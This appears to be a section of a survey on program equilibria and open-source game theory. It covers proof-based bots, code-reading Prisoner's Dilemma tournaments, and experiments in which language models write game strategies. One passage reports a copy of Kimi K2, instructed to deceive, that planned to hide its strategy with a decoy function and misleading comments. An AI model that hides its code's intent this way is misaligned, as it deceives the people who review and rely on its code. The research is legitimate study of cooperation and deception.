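Critch and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the results should extend to any reasoner that can represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the resources they require. They also analyse a DupocBot that proves its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and then cooperates with probability q itself. When two of these bots play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95. This allows for uncertain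 behaviour, but the program still needs a proof about the probability.

They propose an affidavit for human institutions. Two organisations inspect each other's rules and culture, confirm that each will cooperate once it is confident that the other will, and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If the inspections are thorough enough, the prediction is self-fulfilling without a contract. Barasz and colleagues were more cautious in 2014. They thought governments and corporations might resemble their programs more closely than individual people do, but didn't consider the application straightforward. Unlike DupocBot's code, which fixes its response to every opponent, an institution's rules can leave much of its behaviour open.

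## Testing submitted programs against one another

A tournament measures how well a program does against whatever other people submit. A proof cannot establish this, though it can establish what one program does against another. The organiser must decide which languages entrants may use, how long a program may run, what it scores if it fails to answer, and whether programs can read one another's code or only run it. The organiser also decides which opponents to include, which can determine who wins.

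### Tournaments between people

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which each program received its opponent's source code. Entrants wrote in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to run another. Each program met every other program once and had ten seconds to return a move. If a program crashed, ran out of time or returned anything other than a move, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected, so nobody could gain by stalling or by making an opponent stall. Two programs that simulated each other until time ran out would each get 0, less than they would get for mutual defection.

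Margaret Sy won against 20 other entrants. Her program and the two runners-up ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, hers with a bias towards defection. A single simulation doesn't reliably predict what such a program will do. But each pair met only once, so luck also affected the scores, and a second run could have produced a different order. An organiser can reduce this effect by having each pair play many times and by limiting programs by the number of steps they execute instead of their running time in seconds.

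The 2014 tournament switched to Haskell and to a repeated (iterated) Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs could run their opponents under conditions they chose, but they couldn't read the code. CliqueBot and programs that search for proofs don't work under these rules, so the tournament tested only how well programs used simulation and the history of play.

In the Darwin Game, which the forum user lsusr ran in 2020, programs that scored higher got more copies in the next generation. On each turn, two programs each named a whole number from 0 to 5, and each scored its own number if the total was 5 or less. Several entrants agreed to include a shared block of code so that their programs could recognise one another and cooperate. The winner was EarlyBirdMimicBot, by the user Multicore. Exploiting weak programs helps only for a while in a contest like this, because they soon die out.

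### How the field changes the ranking

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how each of eight programs plays against every other, which makes it possible to score different tournaments between them. (Some of the programs in their paper come from Mennen's tournament.) Four of the eight are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Within this field, the others behave as follows:

- TitForTatBot cooperates with the programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.
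- OBot cooperates only with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects only against programs that cooperate with DefectBot.
- EBot defects against CooperateBot, DefectBot and DBot.

The table gives total scores with the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0) when each program plays every other entry once.

| Program | Eight entries | Five more CooperateBots | Five more DupocBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 23 | 38 | 38 |
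| OBot | 21 | 36 | 26 |
| TitForTatBot | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| DefectBot | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| EBot | 14 | 39 | 14 |
| CupodBot | 14 | 29 | 14 |
| CooperateBot | 12 | 27 | 27 |
| DBot | 8 | 33 | 8 |

DupocBot wins the tournament with eight entries. When five more CooperateBots are added, it drops to third because it cooperates with them while DefectBot and EBot exploit them. If each of the original eight programs also plays a copy of itself, TitForTatBot rises to 23 and overtakes OBot, which defects against itself and reaches 22.

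DupocBot's win also depends on its failing to find two proofs. DBot and EBot both cooperate with it, but Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that the proofs of this are too long for DupocBot to find, so it defects and gets 5 from each. Whether such proofs are too long is an open question, and it also leaves the bounded PrudentBot unresolved. If DupocBot found both proofs, it would cooperate with both bots, its score would fall to 19, and OBot would win.

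A ranking within a fixed field is a poor guide to what happens once other people respond to that ranking. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also model a population in which programs that score above average become more common, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Every random starting mixture they simulated ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In some runs only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three programs cooperate with one another, so they earn the same payoff whatever their shares of the population.

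They are not equally secure, however. DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot could invade a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs can earn more against DupocBots than DupocBot does. The choice of programs again makes some difference, since 97.5% of starting mixtures reached full cooperation in a library of ten programs. The calculation also takes the programs as given, so it can't show whether anyone facing these opponents would think of writing DupocBot.

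### Programs written by language models

Language models can write a new program after every game, so researchers can watch strategies develop. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a Python library. They asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran the programs to check the answers.

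The researchers repeated the test twice to find out whether the models were relying on names such as "TitForTat". They first removed comments and replaced class names, then turned nearly every name into a random string. The table shows accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
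| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models lost only a few points when the names were removed, so they must have been using the structure of the code. They did worse on the 85 programs that randomise. Some of those errors may come from the answer key, since a program that defects with probability 5% in each round plays ten rounds without defecting about 60% of the time. The test also uses an opponent that never reads code, so a model could score well and still fail to predict what two programs do when each inspects the other.

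Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used only Kimi K2 to play the games. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model each wrote a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds against each other. Before writing, each copy received the results so far and its opponent's previous program. While running, each program also received its opponent's current source code. The programs played either the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

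The researchers gave the copies one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or maximise it and deceive your opponent where that helps. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies. The copies told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence. The cooperative copies mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program and sometimes imitated it. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

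In both games, the programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of moves. The copies still responded to each other's code when they wrote new programs. From the second round on, GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the programs unrelated to the opponent's previous one. So most of the reasoning about code happened between games, and the programs ended up playing much as they would have if the code had been hidden.

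One deceptive copy in the Coin Game planned a program that would try each of its possible moves, work out the opponent's reply, and choose the move with the best result. It planned to hide this with a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contains neither. The program does look one move ahead, but it never uses the opponent's current code. It predicts replies using the rule the opponent followed in the previous round, which is written into the program itself, so its predictions would fail if the opponent had changed that rule.

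All three kinds of copy earned the most when paired with a cooperative one. The paper plots these payoffs without listing them, and describes the cooperative copies' losses to the other two kinds as moderate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population that starts with equal shares of each kind. In the Coin Game, the copies that only maximise their score take over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative copies is stable, but so is a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write.

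The paper describes the outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but this is stronger than the evidence supports. The population model compares only three instructions given to the same model, so it leaves open whether a player could earn more by submitting some other program.

They also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code looks similar. In ten games of 20 rounds, pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, both programs cooperated again 305 of 306 times. Independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout. But the prompt also suggested opening with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat, and two programs that do this will cooperate without comparing any code. A fairer test would include opponents with similar code that defect and opponents with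 different code that cooperate.

More capable models have appeared since these experiments. Repeating them would be cheap, since the whole study cost less than $50.

### Whether the opponent's code helps a player win

Giving some players the code and withholding it from others is a more direct test. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, did this with newer models and four competitive games, including a snake game and a tank battle. A model called the challenger writes a program to beat a fixed target program, sees the results of 30 games, and revises its program, for five rounds. It works under one of three conditions:

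- **Blind:** the challenger knows only the rules of the game and its own results.
- **Recovered:** it also receives another program that imitates the target.
- **Oracle:** it receives the target's true source code.

The imitations come from the main part of the benchmark, in which a model has to reconstruct a hidden program from its behaviour. In each of five rounds, the model watches the target play 20 opponents and may write up to five more to provoke revealing moves. Rahmani and colleagues compare the reconstruction's actions with the target's in the same situations. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target. Writing test opponents helped the stronger models more than the weaker ones, whose test programs often stood still or did nothing.

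All five challengers won more often with the recovered code than when playing blind, and more often still with the true code. Seeing the true code gave GPT-5 a large advantage at first, but that advantage shrank towards zero as the blind version learned from its results. For weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, the advantage persisted.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that challengers with low blind win rates gained the most from seeing code. The correlation between blind win rate and gain from the true code ranges from −0.41 to −0.81, depending on the model. Some of this is an artefact of how they calculate the gain, which is the informed win rate minus the blind one. A challenger that was merely unlucky in its blind games would show a low blind win rate and a large gain even if the code were useless. The persistent advantage of the weaker models over all five rounds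 is better evidence. (The paper gives the number of tournaments as 540 in one place and 720 in another, while the design it describes implies 900.)

The recovered condition probably overstates how well reconstruction works, because the researchers chose the five targets in each game that the models had reconstructed best. The targets also never change and never read the challenger's code, so the experiment shows that code helps a model beat a program that can't respond. It doesn't test whether two programs that read each other would cooperate. In these games one side wins at the other's expense, so revealing code can only hurt a player, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it can lead the other side to cooperate.

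### When a program knows only part of its opponent

A program may have only partial information about its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A program with caution level α cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. Suppose a version of DupocBot has a caution level of 0.6 and believes that its opponent is a cooperative program with probability 0.7 and DefectBot with probability 0.3. It cooperates, so DefectBot exploits it if that is the actual opponent, even though DupocBot can't be exploited when it has full information.

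Two sets of experiments with the same eight programs varied how much the beliefs reveal. In one set, beliefs depended on how similarly two programs behave, and in the other, on how similar their code is. At every level of caution tested, more information led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where programs knew very little. This held for both the most cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that evolved in a population.

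Suppose each player can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Neither player can then reward or punish the other's move, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the base game. They apply this to testing a program by running it on sample inputs. Such tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

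These experiments isolate the effect of information because the payoffs and programs stay the same. But the beliefs come from a formula the researchers chose. A real program would have to form its own beliefs from what it could observe, and the experiments don't test how well it could do that.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues give each program only one number, a measure of how different the two programs are. In their main example, each player submits a threshold, and the program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

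A player who lowers the threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 1/2, makes the programs less alike. That player's program then cooperates with probability 1 − 2d and the opponent's with probability 1 − d. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the temptation payoff is 4, the player's expected payoff is

3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d

so lowering the threshold doesn't pay, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. It isn't one with the temptation payoff of 5 used here. The expected payoff is then 3 + d − 2d², which reaches 3.125 at d = 1/4. The most cooperative equilibrium between such programs has both players submitting a threshold of 2/3, and each program then cooperates two thirds of the time.

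The paper proves a folk theorem that any outcome giving each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of similarity. The measure in the proof is 0 if both players submit the prescribed programs and 1 if either submits anything else, so it works much like CliqueBot. The paper also shows that, with more natural measures, the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and treats both players equally. This avoids the lopsided equilibria that are possible when programs can read each other's full code.

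Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play such games by repeatedly adjusting each to the other. Randomly initialised networks generally ended up defecting. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria. Neither the networks nor the threshold programs analyse any code, so these results show that a program can cooperate while knowing little about its opponent. Both approaches depend on someone trustworthy to measure the similarity.

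### An agent whose predictor reads its policy

Researchers have also tested agents against a predictor instead of another player. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, put an agent in a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which is a single number p, the probability that the agent one-boxes. If the predictor's accuracy is a, it fills the opaque box with probability

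q = p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)

and the agent's expected payoff is 10q + (1 − p). Raising p increases the payoff if 10(2a − 1) is greater than 1, which means if a is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it.

The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that lets it choose the policy with the best worst case without assigning probabilities to every uncertainty. That feature has no effect here, because the agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and has nothing to learn. It compares policies before the predictor acts, as someone submitting a program would, and any agent that did so would choose the same p. The predictor also receives a number instead of a program, so the experiment doesn't test reasoning about code.

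An agent that learns by trial and error could do worse. Suppose it keeps an average of what each act has earned and gradually favours the act with the higher average. At any probability p of one-boxing, two-boxing earns $1 more on average, so the agent shifts towards it. As p falls, an accurate predictor fills the box less often, and both averages drop. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and others that learners of this general type can settle only on ratifiable policies, which may not be the best ones.
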